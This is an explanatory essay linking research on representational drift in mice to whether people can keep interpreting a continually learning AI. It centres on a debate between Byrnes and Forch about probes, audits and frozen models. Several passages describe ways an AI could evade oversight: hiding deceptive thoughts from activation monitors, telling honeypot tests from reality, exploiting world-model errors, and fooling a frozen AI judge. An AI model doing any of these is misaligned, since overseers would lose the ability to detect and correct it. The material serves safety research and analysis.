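# Representational drift and online learning: can the world model of a continually learning AI stay interpreted?

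## What it means to interpret a world model that keeps changing

Representational drift is a gradual change in how neurons respond to familiar things while the animal's behaviour stays the same. A clear example comes from the hippocampus, a brain region that mammals use for memory and navigation, where neurons called place cells each fire when the animal is in a particular location. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) trained mice to run back and forth on an 84-centimetre track and recorded their hippocampal cells through a head-mounted microscope in ten sessions over 45 days. The track was familiar to the mice and did not change. Yet the set of place cells that covered it on one day overlapped by only about 25 per cent with the set five days later, and by about 15 per cent with the set thirty days later. Cells that rejoined the set generally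 fired at the same location as before.

An animal running up and down a track can make few mistakes, so a task with a score illustrates the point better. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) describes an experiment by Laura Driscoll and colleagues in which mice steered through a virtual T-shaped maze and turned left or right according to a visual cue. The mice chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time for weeks, while the task-related activity in their posterior parietal cortex, a region they need for the task, reorganised almost entirely.

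A chart of these cells made in the first week would have matched them poorly by the last. A similar worry applies to artificial intelligence. Researchers try to work out what a network's internal states mean, and Steven Byrnes points out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026) that a future brain-like AI would keep changing while they did so.

### From neurons to probes

A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or network encodes something, such as a place, an odour or a concept. The cells that fire while the mouse sits at the left end of its track make up its representation of that end. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022) warn in *Representational drift* that an animal trained to turn right at a signal need not hold any inner picture of the signal, because its neural activity only has to develop into a right turn. Rule and colleagues use the term more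 modestly, for activity that correlates with stimuli, actions or cognitive variables, which is enough for most of what follows.

A neuron's tuning is how its response depends on some variable. A place cell tuned to the middle of the track fires most there and stops firing towards the ends.

In a population code, many neurons carry information jointly. Rule and colleagues give an example with two neurons whose activities are y₁ and y₂. If the brain encodes a feature in the sum y₁ + y₂, the difference y₁ − y₂ can drift without affecting the encoded feature. An experimenter who recorded only the first neuron would see its activity drift and might wrongly conclude that the code was unstable.

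A decoder is an algorithm that reads a variable from recorded neural activity. Ziv and colleagues built decoders that estimated where a mouse was on its track. Decoders tested on the day they were trained had a median error that was nearly always below 7 centimetres, and those trained up to thirty days earlier had median errors of roughly 7 to 13 centimetres. But the older decoders used only cells with place fields on both days, and identifying those cells requires recordings from the later day, so the result doesn't show how well an old decoder would work without them.

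A decoder can fail completely even when the neural activity still contains all the information about position. Suppose that when the mouse is at the left end, neuron A fires ten times a second and neuron B twice, and that at the right end the rates are reversed. A decoder that subtracts B's rate from A's gets +8 for left and −8 for right. If the two neurons swap roles over a month, the decoder gets every answer wrong, though subtracting A's rate from B's would correct it.

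In an artificial network, the weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and the activations are the numbers those units produce for a given input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to detect one property. For example, they might collect activations while a language model processes true and false statements, then train a probe to tell the two apart. A probe that runs while the model is in use is called an activation monitor.

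Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for many properties at once without naming them beforehand. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a long list of features, using only a few for each set. One feature might be active mainly on text about bridges, and a person would then label it "bridges". Probes and feature labels, like decoders, describe the network they were made on. A probe or label is stale if it was accurate when made but has lost accuracy because the system changed.

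### What counts as drift

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition of drift. It defines drift as change in the representation of a task that accumulates over time, does not revert, and leaves performance on that task unchanged. A task here is a group of inputs that a system has to make decisions about, such as images to classify or odours to tell apart.

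They also put it as a formula. A layer l in a network takes the activity of the layer below, applies its weights, and produces its own activity:

h_l = h_(l−1) · w_l + ε

Here ε is noise that fluctuates around zero. The layer has drifted if a change in the weights makes its activity h_l differ between two moments while the input x and the output y stay the same, so that Δh_l > 0 (best read as the size of the difference). The formula is a little narrower than the definition in words because it attributes drift only to changes in the weights. The same researchers accept that a lasting change in how readily a neuron fires could also produce drift, with no change at the synapses.

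In the definition of drift, "does not revert" excludes momentary noise. A neuron may respond weakly in one session because the animal's attention lapsed or the neuron's synapses happened to release less transmitter, and then recover. Two recordings are not enough to distinguish this from drift, which is why van der Veldt and colleagues recommend long studies with as many samples as possible. "Leaves performance unchanged" excludes learning and forgetting. When an ordinary artificial network learns a second task without precautions against forgetting, its activations for the first task shift and its performance on that task drops sharply. Under this definition, that shift is forgetting, even though it may look just like drift.

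The definition assumes that the inputs and the behaviour are identical at both moments, which, as they acknowledge, is rarely true in living animals. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, showed fourteen adults the same images in six sessions over two to four weeks and tracked their eyes. The further apart two sessions were, the more the places people looked at differed. The brain will respond differently to different glimpses of a picture even if its code has not changed, so some apparent drift may come from changes in where people look.

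The field has not settled on this or any other definition. The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes a meeting of roughly 100 neuroscientists on the subject and reports that researchers still disagree about what "representation" and "drift" mean. The 2025 definition has the advantage of applying to both brains and artificial networks.

### World models, frozen and otherwise

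A world model is the part of a learning system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. For the mouse in the T-maze, it would include the shape of the maze and which cue means a reward on the left.

Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised since) uses "brain-like AGI" to mean artificial general intelligence that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain. No such system exists. Byrnes distinguishes it from today's large language models and describes its world model as one or more huge data structures that the system builds from scratch during its lifetime. They would hold everything from the usual colour of tyres to hunches about which trick suits which sort of maths problem. None of the entries would come with a label, because no person put them in. This description draws on his own hypothesis that the cortex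 learns its contents from scratch, which he says evolutionary psychologists, among others, are likely to reject.

Such a system also differs in when it learns. Developers usually train a language model on a very large body of data and then freeze its weights. During a conversation, the model's activations change from one word to the next, but its weights do not. A probe on a frozen model can still make mistakes, for instance on inputs unlike any in its training data, but it will not become outdated, because the network stays the same. Even if a developer releases an updated model every few months, each release is frozen, so people have a fixed network to interpret until the next one.

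Online learning makes lasting changes to a system's weights or stored knowledge while the system is in use, with no separate training phase, so there is no fixed model to interpret. Animals learn this way all the time, but artificial networks have had trouble with it because, without special measures, they forget old tasks as they learn new ones.

### Change of encoding and change of content

Interpreting a world model is like cataloguing a library. The books are what the system knows, and their shelf positions are how it stores them. Whoever interprets the system writes the catalogue, which gives each book's position and a line on its contents.

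If a library's staff reshelve every book overnight, the encoding changes but the content does not. Every position in the catalogue is now wrong, but a new list of positions would fix the catalogue. If the staff instead leave the books in place but rewrite them, the content changes. The catalogue still leads to the right shelf, but its descriptions no longer match the books. If both happen on the same night, a reader who opens an unfamiliar book cannot tell whether it is the old book rewritten or a different one moved from another shelf.

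A two-layer linear artificial network can undergo a pure change of encoding. The network computes y = W₂W₁x and has hidden activity h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to Ah but leaves the output the same for every input, because A and its inverse cancel. A linear probe that multiplied h by a vector v will misread the new activity. If A is known, using vA⁻¹ instead recovers the old readings exactly. Fitting such a correction from data is called realignment. In a similar experiment in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a network's weights took a random walk among settings that all compute the same function, and the best linear decoder for the starting point rapidly lost accuracy.

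Even in a brain, the relations between representations may survive drift. *Statistical learning and representational drift* (Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, 2025) illustrates this with a ring of points on a chess pawn. When the pawn turns, the coordinates of every point change but the distances between the points stay the same. The paper reports a similar pattern in the auditory cortex of mice, where single neurons' responses to fifteen tones shifted over days while the pattern of similarities among the tones largely held. Driscoll and colleagues propose that routine upkeep shifts and rotates the whole structure, whereas new learning alters its geometry. If that were reliable, an outside observer could use the geometry to distinguish learning from upkeep.

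It probably cannot be fully reliable. The matrix A in the example above can stretch and skew the hidden activity as well as rotate it, which can change every distance while the network still computes exactly what it did before. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a perfectly regular ring of eight points looks the same after an eighth of a turn, even though each point has taken its neighbour's place.

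Changes of content also differ in how they affect a decoder. If the reward moves from the left arm of the maze to the right and the mouse notices, the mouse revises a belief. A decoder for "where the mouse expects the reward" would still work and would correctly decode the new belief, though earlier records of the belief would be out of date. If the mouse learns about a new kind of object, the same decoder gives no information about it. A concept whose boundaries move is harder to handle, because a probe for "threat" may then respond as strongly as ever to something its makers would no longer call a threat.

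Drift is defined by performance on one task at a time, so a system that shows drift may also have learned something new. A mouse that scores 90 per cent in the maze before and after a month may have learned a good deal in between that the maze doesn't test. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), artificial networks learned one task after another with the help of replay, which means rehearsing old material alongside new. They retained the earlier tasks, while their representation of the first task moved further with each task that followed. This is drift when measured on the first task, but the networks had also learned new content.

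Sometimes the encoding may be part of the content. Rubin, Geva and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, found that the set of active cells in mice changed regularly enough over time for a decoder to identify, in most cases, the day a recording was made. They suggested but did not show that the brain uses this signal. If it does, then which cells are active also records the date.

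*Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* raises the question of whether a change in the signals one brain region receives from another reflects a change in the outside world or only in the upstream circuitry. A person monitoring an AI that learns online would face a similar question with more possible answers. Suppose that a probe for deception stops raising alarms after months of occasional ones. This could happen for several reasons, and the probe's output would be the same for each. The system may have stopped deceiving anyone, its way of encoding deception may have changed so that the probe no longer detects it, or its concept of deception may have narrowed until it no longer covers what its developers had in mind.

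## Three views on whether interpretations of a learning system expire

No one has built a brain-like AGI, so the disagreement over whether one could stay interpreted rests only on arguments and analogies. Steven Byrnes expects any interpretation to go out of date faster than people could update it. Several neuroscientists have argued that single neurons change their roles while the population keeps its structure. If the same held for an AI, its interpreters could carry their old labels forward. Valentin Forch, who debated Byrnes in a 2026 comment thread, would avoid the problem by interpreting the system's world model once and then testing its plans in simulation before letting it act.

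### Byrnes: interpretations expire faster than people can renew them

Byrnes revised his series in January 2026 and described the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). He added a passage in response to several people he had talked to who saw interpretability as a simple, complete solution to the safety of brain-like AGI.

His worry starts from how much such a system would have learned for itself. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he applies his hypothesis of learning from scratch to more than 90 per cent of the human brain. If a brain-like AGI had a similar split, people would have to find out nearly everything it knew by studying it. Byrnes grants that they might come to understand any given entry in its world model if they had enough time. He then raises four objections to relying on that:

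1. Some entries may defy understanding. His example is a charismatic salesperson, who relies on thousands of learned heuristics that are implicit and hard to describe.
2. If one entry takes careful scrutiny, people need some way of dealing with millions of them.
3. The system keeps learning and changing as it runs, so people may have to keep pausing it to analyse its world model and its desires again.
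4. A firm that keeps pausing its AGI may lose to a more careless firm that lets its own run at full speed.

The salesperson's rule and the millions of entries would be hard to interpret even in a frozen model. A researcher might find every unit that is active when the salesperson decides to drop the price and still be unable to put the rule into words. But researchers could work through a frozen model at their own pace, because their finished labels would not become outdated.

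The objection about competition depends on how long each re-analysis takes. If it took a minute a day, hardly any firm would lose its market by pausing for it. Byrnes expects each round to be a huge research project, while a competitor runs 100,000 copies of its own system without pausing.

Byrnes gave the argument some numbers in an exchange with Forch under his own post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. In the post he argues that an AI whose abilities come from reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by reward, would by default be indifferent to people's welfare. In the comments he supposes that the AI's world model is a relative of a Bayes net, a network whose nodes stand for possible facts and whose connections record how strongly one fact bears on another. It has 10 million unlabelled nodes and 1 billion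 connections. One connection is that node 1984357 implies node 9238572 with a strength of 0.16209. This means roughly that a certain brand of tyre often comes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody reading the list of connections would know that. A plan is a list of a few thousand more node numbers.

Byrnes made these figures up as a concrete example. They work out to an average of 100 outgoing connections per node, which gives some idea of what careful scrutiny might involve. To guess what a node means, a researcher would look at the nodes it connects to, but those hundred or so neighbours are unlabelled too.

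Byrnes then asks Forch how anybody would find out whether a particular plan would kill 200 million people, and how the check could happen in time. A person doing a task consults their world model perhaps five times a second and edits it about as often, and an AGI running at human speed would presumably do the same. Having a human inspect every plan and edit would slow the system down by many orders of magnitude. If a machine did it instead, he asks how that would work.

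The example involves no representational drift. Node 1984357 keeps its number throughout, whereas drift would reassign the node numbers. The edits only change what the system believes about tyres or add something new. Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't require artificial units to change their roles as mouse neurons do, and most of it would still hold if artificial networks were found to barely drift.

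The numbers are less alarming on one point than he may have intended. If each edit changed a single connection, five edits a second would take more than six years to reach every connection once, and most of the map would stay accurate for a long time. But learning a new concept presumably changes many connections together, and a single changed belief can matter more than many unchanged ones. How fast a map expires therefore depends on which entries change and whether anybody can tell, as well as on the speed of editing.

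Byrnes supports work to advance interpretability and would gladly use it as one part of a plan, but he rejects the inference that nobody needs to worry about safety because interpretability is tractable. Some people have told him that the world model of a brain-like AGI would be easier to understand than that of a large language model. He calls this a red herring because all four objections would still need answers. In the thread he compares it to a choice between asteroids 100 and 150 kilometres wide, where either would kill everyone, though he would choose the smaller one.

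### The neuroscientists: neurons change roles and the structure persists

In their 2019 review, Rule and colleagues set out the case for stable structure in the brain. They borrow some ideas from machine learning but make no claim about interpreting artificial networks, so anyone who applies their case to an AGI is extending it.

They illustrate the idea with the mice in the T-shaped maze. Suppose a microscope records 500 neurons. The activity at one moment is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space, and a session gives a cloud of these points. Rule and colleagues describe an algorithm that flattens the cloud to two dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together. It uses no information about the maze or the mouse's position, yet the flattened cloud is shaped like a T. The algorithm can recover this shape each day, even as the neurons' roles change.

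An interpreter who labelled the stem and the two arms of the cloud in the first week could transfer the labels to the T in a later recording without knowing how each neuron had changed. The two arms mirror each other, so the interpreter would need at least one extra fact to tell them apart, such as which way the mouse turned on a single trial.

One reason to expect the structure to last is that a large population has a lot of room to drift harmlessly, as the difference y₁ − y₂ could in the two-neuron example. Rule and colleagues call such harmless directions the "null space". Say that there are N neurons and that the encoded information depends on d directions. If one day's drift moves the activity a squared distance s² in a random direction, the part of this that falls in the coding directions will on average be

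s² · d/N

With two coding directions and 500 neurons, that is 0.4 per cent of the total. The rest falls in the null space.

But the harmful part adds up. If each day's step is random and independent of the last, the squared distance moved in the coding directions after t days is on average t · s² · d/N. After 250 days, the coding directions in this example would have moved as far as the whole population moves in one day. Rule and colleagues expect such changes to accumulate until redundancy can no longer absorb them, and conclude that the brain needs some continual correction.

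The correction could come from several sources. The mouse gets a reward after each correct trial, which could keep its representations within the range that produces correct turns. The brain may also rehearse old material offline. Rule and colleagues also propose that brain regions learn to predict one another's activity. When one region drifts, another would receive input it did not predict, and the error would change its synapses until the two were consistent again. They had no direct evidence for these error signals and called for experiments to look for them.

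This proposal is probably the best reason for an interpreter to be hopeful. If one part of the brain can keep reading another part that drifts, by adjusting how it reads, an outside observer might be able to do the same. An observer of an artificial network would even have an advantage over someone who records a sample of neurons, because researchers can record every unit. But the observer might lack the feedback needed to adjust. Researchers can correct a position decoder by using a camera to see where the mouse is, but they have no comparably direct way to check whether an AI is being deceptive.

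Other work also supports looking for stability in the population. Rule and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Juan Gallego and colleagues, who found that the activity of neurons in the motor system stays close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, and that the pattern of correlations across the population stays the same from one kind of movement to another. This is stability across tasks rather than across months. Rule and colleagues also stress that drift does not occur in every brain area or every task. For example, the neurons behind a well-practised birdsong keep their roles for a long time.

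Part of their argument is less encouraging for AI safety. They reason that a neuron several connections away from the senses or the muscles is only weakly tied to the outside world, so the neurons involved in abstract representations and high-level plans are freest to reorganise. Safety researchers would want to track exactly those representations. For example, an AGI's encoding of "the road is wet" may stay fairly stable because input from its cameras keeps correcting it, while its encoding of "the developers must not find out" has much less to keep it stable.

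Learning also adds new content. When Laura Driscoll's mice learned new cues, the neurons that took part in the new associations also served the old ones. Rule and colleagues take this as a sign that some drift may be learning. An interpreter who can follow the old structure through such a change keeps the old labels, but still has to find out what the additions mean. So if the neuroscientists' case carries over to AI, it deals with the worry that the encoding moves, but does little to address the edits in Byrnes's network of tyres and hubcaps, which change the content.

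### Forch: interpret the world model once and screen the plans

Forch agrees with Byrnes that a system trained entirely by reinforcement learning would be ruthless, but disagrees about what makes the human brain special. He thinks it is perception, meaning the ability to find a robust hierarchy of abstractions in chaotic sensory input. Methods for planning already exist, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of actions in a model and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. He sees no need to have unintelligible networks learn new ones.

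Developers could therefore train a system with brain-like perception, discard the part that pursues goals, and keep the world model, which conventional planning software would then query. Forch hopes this would replace the problem of giving an AI the right goals with that of making its representations understandable.

In the safety check he proposes, researchers who had mapped the world model would use it to simulate what a policy would do. A policy is the part of a system that chooses an action in any given state. The policy would choose an action, the world model would predict the next state, and this would repeat for as long as the researchers wanted. They would reject a policy if, in the simulated futures, it killed 200 million people, did significantly more harm than people statistically do in daily life, or had strange effects far away from its assigned goal. They could also add honeypots,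 which are situations that tempt a policy to misbehave, and discard the policy if it looked suspicious.

This lets Forch answer the question about reading a plan from a list of node numbers. He says the world model encodes actions and states, and a planner derives plans from them. Researchers could carry out a plan in the model and read the result instead of reading the plan directly. They would still have to know what the states meant, but Forch expects far fewer than 100 high-level states to be active at any moment, and asks Byrnes how many things he can imagine at once. Researchers could find the high-level states by changing the inputs slightly and seeing which states stayed stable. He thinks this would be easier than what the AI company Anthropic is doing with its language models, partly because he expects a brain-like world model to be more compact and closer to the way people think.

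His proposal also reduces how much people have to interpret, though he doesn't put it this way. To screen a plan for mass death, researchers need reliable labels for death and the states that lead to it, but not for unrelated things like hubcaps.

The screen would miss anything the world model got wrong. Another commenter in the thread points out that a long search for good plans tends to find ones that exploit errors in the model. A plan might score highly on the system's internal measure of obedience without being obedient. Byrnes, replying to someone else, doubts that staged experiments would fool a smart AI, because it could tell them from the real world. Forch remarks that any future machine with internet access will know the whole debate about AI safety and how people think a model should behave. Besides helping a well-meaning system, that knowledge would help a badly motivated one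 pass the test.

Byrnes also doubts that throwing away suspicious policies would help. If interpretability revealed that an AI was scheming against its developers, he would expect a second training run to produce the same result. Training the AI against the warning signal would teach it to hide its thoughts. Both problems would remain even if people had a perfect interpretation of the AI that never expired.

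### Whether a frozen system could do enough

Byrnes's main reply to Forch is that useful autonomous work requires continual learning. In his example, a mathematician named Bob tries a proof strategy on a certain type of problem, fails, and is less likely to try that strategy the next time he meets a similar problem. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning and thinks Bob's success at mathematics consists of countless such adjustments. People go on learning while they use their expertise, as when a pianist learns new songs or a lawyer gets a case unlike any before. A system that developers had mapped and then frozen could no longer learn this way.

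He asked Forch for a concrete example of a very impactful use of a world model on its own. Forch said he could not name much beyond self-driving cars and other autonomous robots, but thought those were quite a big deal. He said a model that predicted a car and its surroundings 50 times a second, and stayed reliable for 30 seconds ahead, would be extremely useful. Byrnes is thinking of more ambitious systems, such as an AI that founds a company and runs it for years, or one that invents a new science. He thinks the market for such systems is so large that somebody will build them unless others prevent it by force.

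A frozen model might get around this by taking notes, which may be the best chance freezing has of working. A different commenter in the thread asked whether competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent things if they wrote everything down and kept improving their notes. The idea would also suit interpreters, who might be able to read the notes even if they couldn't understand the weights.

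Byrnes's answer is "obviously not". He imagines that the adults come from a time before linear algebra and have to invent it, one after another, with an hour each. Linear algebra is made up of interlinked concepts such as matrices, rank and eigenvectors, and a newcomer needs far longer than an hour to absorb enough of them to add anything. Nobody would ever reach the frontier, however good the notes were. The example is persuasive about people, but whether it applies to an AI depends on how much a frozen network can absorb from notes in one session, which could be much more than a person can.

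Developers could also freeze only the part that judges. Byrnes considers an AI judge whose weights stay fixed while it rates another AI that continues to learn. He expects the learner to find ways of fooling the judge if training pushes hard towards high ratings, and to drift too far for gentle corrections to bring it back if training pushes gently. A frozen Thought Assessor, his term for a learned function that scores a system's current thought on one dimension, such as whether it involves deception, could have similar problems.

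Forch finally answers that addressing Byrnes's fears requires only an audit of the policy for sociopathy, and that developers can run the policy at full speed once it passes. He accepts that the audit may take a while, but says it would be insane to skip safety tests on systems with that much autonomy. To deal with the careless competitor, he would rather take a political approach and persuade people to embargo superintelligence research.

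This answer works if the policy that passes the audit is the one that keeps running. If the policy keeps learning, the audit describes an earlier version of it. Developers might freeze the policy and let only the world model learn, but the policy takes its input from the world model. If the world model's encoding drifted, the policy would be like an old decoder given new neural activity, and could choose badly without having changed. Developers would have to realign the two or retrain the policy, and then repeat the audit. If they freeze both parts, the audit stays valid, but Byrnes's doubts about usefulness apply again.

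Forch could still let the system learn in stages, auditing it at length after each stage and then releasing a frozen version, much as developers release language models today. The disagreement would then be about how long a system can stay frozen before it falls behind.

### The four questions on which the views part

The amount and cause of drift matter most to anyone who wants to apply the neuroscience to AI. An artificial network might not drift if the cause is the constant replacement of biological synapses, but a brain-like AGI probably would if the cause is learning. Byrnes can accept either answer, although heavy drift would strengthen his case.

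Interpreters who hope to keep using their labels as the system learns also need to know whether the structure persists while the units change. This matters to Forch too, because a world model with a stable structure would need a full mapping only once, even if it kept learning a little.

The concepts may also change along with their encoding. If the system's concept of harm no longer matched the one its developers had labelled, a persistent structure would be of limited use, and a simulated plan could pass Forch's screen by the wrong standard.

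Finally, people disagree about whether re-analysis can keep up with the system's learning. Byrnes assumes that each round of re-analysis would be slow and that competitors would not wait. If tools could update an old interpretation with little effort while the system ran, his objections about pausing and competition would be much weaker. His remaining objection would be that nobody can put some of the world model's entries into words.

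## What recordings over days and weeks show

To measure drift, an experimenter has to record a neuron, find it again weeks later, and show that the animal's behaviour and surroundings stayed the same. A failure at any of these steps can look like drift. The Transmitter reports that many neuroscientists dismissed the first findings as error. They suspected, for instance, that the electrodes had slipped and begun to record different cells.

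### Following the same neurons for weeks

Most of the experiments use calcium imaging. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so researchers give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium rises, and film the glow through a microscope. Software then picks out each cell as a patch of pixels that brighten and dim together. The mice on the 84-centimetre track carried a microscope weighing less than two grams, mounted above a thin lens that reached towards the hippocampus.

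The glow is an imperfect record of firing. The protein in the track experiment showed bursts well but often missed single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. A neuron that switched from bursts to scattered spikes would seem to have stopped firing.

Software matches cells between days by laying one session's image over another's and pairing the patches whose positions agree. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), who first reported on the mice in the virtual T-maze in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, also compared every matched cell by eye. Many cells can't be matched across sessions. In *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics*, researchers could identify a little over half of the cells again two weeks later. Most of these methods also can't detect a cell that doesn't fire during a session,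 so a silent neuron looks the same as a lost one.

Electrodes record spikes directly. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) cemented a thin silicon probe with 32 recording sites to each mouse's skull to keep it from shifting against the brain. They told neurons apart mainly by the shape of their recorded spikes.

### Hippocampus: a changing cast with fixed parts

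Over ten sessions on the track, the researchers found 2,960 cells in four mice, all in CA1, the part of the hippocampus that most of these experiments record. About 31 per cent of the cells were active in any one session. Over the full ten sessions, 2.8 per cent were active in every session and 57 per cent in only one or two. A cell active in one session was more likely than chance to be active in another. The probability was about 60 per cent for sessions five days apart and 40 per cent for sessions thirty days apart, compared with 31 per cent if each session's active cells had been drawn at random.

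The overlap among place cells fell from 25 per cent at five days to 15 per cent at thirty, but it stayed above chance. If the place cells had been chosen at random each time, the overlap would have been roughly 6 per cent, because only about a fifth of the active cells had a place field, meaning a spot where the cell reliably fires. The fall matters more than the low starting point. On average the microscope detected activity on only 17 per cent of a mouse's passes through a place field, so a cell could easily miss the statistical threshold on a given day through bad luck. But such misses would reduce the overlap equally at five days and at thirty, so only a change that accumulates can explain the decline.

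Some place fields last much longer than these averages suggest. For *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* (2025), Chen, Yao and colleagues trained six mice in mazes whose correct route ran for eight to nine metres past 17 decision points, and imaged CA1 for up to 56 days. Most cells had several place fields, between six and seven on average, giving thousands of fields per session. In four of the mice, 352 fields in one maze stayed active continuously for at least 40 days, and 91 for at least 50. A single neuron could have one field that lasted for weeks and others that came and went, so it may be too coarse to label a whole neuron stable.

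The population as a whole changes a lot. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* summarizes earlier recordings in which, by several measures, maps of one environment made at different times differed as much as maps of two different environments. Someone comparing two undated maps could therefore mistake the same room three weeks later for a different room.

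### Parietal cortex: preferences fade but rarely reverse

Driscoll's five mice worked in the T-maze for about a month. The cue was the colour of the walls at the start, and the last stretch before the junction looked the same on every trial. When the researchers used light to silence the parietal region in a separate group of mice, correct choices fell from about 85 per cent to just above chance. The drift is therefore unlikely to be explained by the task not needing these neurons, although the silencing may have spread to neighbouring areas.

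On a given day, about 29 per cent of active neurons were each informative enough for a decoder to distinguish the two kinds of trial using that neuron's activity alone. Only about 2 per cent were this informative every day the researchers identified them. Neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial and seldom reversed it. About 5 per cent reversed their preference, compared with the 45 to 50 per cent expected if a cell's identity had no bearing on its preference.

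The rarity of reversals explains why an old decoder in this region fades and does not fail outright. Suppose that a decoder gives equal weight to many neurons, adding the ones that prefer left trials and subtracting the ones that prefer right trials. Later a share k of them have kept their preference, a share s have reversed it, and the rest have lost it. The decoder's signal is then

k − s

of what it was. Two neurons that swap roles, like A and B in the example of the mouse at either end of its track, give k = 0 and s = 1, so the signal is −1 and every answer is wrong. With s close to zero, the signal only shrinks towards zero, and a larger population can average out much of the noise from neurons that no longer contribute.

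Driscoll and colleagues found much the same when they trained decoders on one day and tested them on later days. Accuracy fell as the interval grew but stayed above chance, and it was higher with 100 cells than with 30. Evidence for the longest intervals is limited, since only two mice contributed to the twenty-day comparison with small groups of cells.

In the same study, the twenty least consistent cells distinguished the two kinds of trial better than the twenty most consistent ones over most of the maze. The consistent cells did well only at the end, when the mouse was already turning. Silencing the region in the first half of a trial greatly impaired the mouse's choice, while silencing it in the second half had no significant effect. An interpreter who kept only the labels that lasted would therefore have had a good account of the turn but a poor account of the earlier activity that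 the mouse needed to choose it.

### Piriform cortex: an old decoder falls to chance

The piriform cortex receives signals about smell from the nose by way of the olfactory bulb. Schoonover and colleagues followed 379 units there in six mice for 32 days, where a unit is a set of spikes attributed to one neuron. The mice had no task and their heads were held still. Every eighth day, they smelled four or eight neutral odours, seven times each.

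The researchers compared how strongly each unit responded to each odour on different days. Within one day, one set of responses accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in another. This fell to 52 per cent after eight days, 31 after sixteen, 22 after twenty-four and 8 after thirty-two. Only 2.8 per cent of the units responded stably to the odours throughout.

They also measured drift as an angle. The response to an odour is an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the correlation r between two days' arrows gives the angle θ between them:

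r = cos θ

The angle between two patterns is 0 degrees if they are identical and 90 if they are unrelated. After the researchers subtracted the variation within a single day, the patterns turned by about 1.3 degrees a day. A curve fitted to the angles levelled off at 89.4 degrees, so an observer would eventually learn almost nothing about the new pattern from the old one.

A linear classifier trained on the first day performed close to chance by day 32. Training it on several earlier days together did not help, so the researchers could not identify a reliable subset of neurons in advance. They also tested only the first fifth of a second after the mouse sniffed, because other work had suggested that this early activity encodes the odour's identity. Accuracy still fell from 74 per cent to 33 per cent, where chance was 25 per cent.

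These mice had no task, so their perception may not have been stable. In a further experiment with five mice, the researchers paired one odour with a mild electric shock. The mice kept retreating from that odour for the rest of the experiment, while its representation drifted at 1.2 degrees a day, about as fast as those of the neutral odours. But the retreat may not depend on the piriform cortex at all, and Schoonover and colleagues themselves question whether the region ultimately determines an odour's identity. The parietal experiment provides stronger evidence on this point because it included silencing.

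The relations among the odours also changed, unlike those among the tones in Eppler's recordings from the auditory cortex. The correlations between responses to different odours drifted, and eventually they matched the first day's correlations little better than they would have with the odour labels shuffled. But the researchers had chosen odours as unlike one another as possible, and earlier work had found shared structure only among similar odours, so there may have been little structure to preserve.

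### Visual cortex: the stimulus decides

Drift in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, depends on what the animal is looking at. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* (Franco and Goard, 2024) summarises the evidence, including a 2021 study by Marks and Goard. Neurons there responded to moving stripes in much the same way for several weeks, but the same neurons' responses to a film of natural scenes changed progressively over days and weeks. Washington University in St. Louis called a similar finding by Ji Xia and colleagues surprising, because neuroscientists had thought this area was relatively stable.

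A spot check can mislead interpreters. If they had re-tested an old map of these neurons with stripes alone, they would have concluded that it was still accurate and then misread the responses to anything more complicated.

### Whether they are the same cells

If software mistakes a neuron for its neighbour, the neuron will appear to have changed its role. In the track experiment, the error in aligning two sessions was less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and even the closest cells were at least six times that far apart. The place cells gave further evidence that the matching was correct, because those that rejoined the active set fired at the same locations as before, whereas mismatched cells would have had fields scattered along the track.

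Chen and colleagues compared each matched pair with the nearest cell that the software had not matched. The matched pairs had more similar shapes, and their centres were closer together. They also checked whether the microscope had moved up or down, which could bring a different layer of cells into view, and found that the image was stable.

Electrode recordings need a different test, because a neuron's spikes may change shape over time. Schoonover and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.97 between a unit's spike shape on the first day and on day 32, compared with 0.31 between different units on the same day. The odour responses of units with less steady signals did not drift more.

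The best evidence against mismatched cells comes from comparisons within one set of neurons. Schoonover and colleagues gave mice some odours daily and others only every eighth day. In the same neurons, responses to the unfamiliar odours drifted more than twice as fast as responses to the familiar ones. A similar argument applies to stripes and films in the visual cortex. If the experimenters had lost track of their cells, the responses to both should have appeared to change together.

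These controls have persuaded most of the doubters. At a meeting described by The Transmitter, five of the roughly 100 neuroscientists voted before the talks that drift was largely a measurement artefact or the product of weak statistics. By the end, none of them definitively held that view. But the controls cannot recover cells that researchers could not find again, so imaging estimates of turnover still depend on how researchers count them.

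### Whether the animal is doing the same thing

A mouse can keep its score while it changes how it runs. Driscoll and colleagues therefore built a model of each neuron that predicted its activity from the mouse's running, its position, the type of trial, the reward and the pauses between trials. In outline, such a model is

expected activity = g(β · x)

where x lists the behaviour and task conditions at a given moment, β holds the weights that describe how this neuron responds to them, and g is a fixed function. If only the behaviour has changed, x is different but the old β still predicts the neuron correctly. If the neuron has changed its role, the old β fails.

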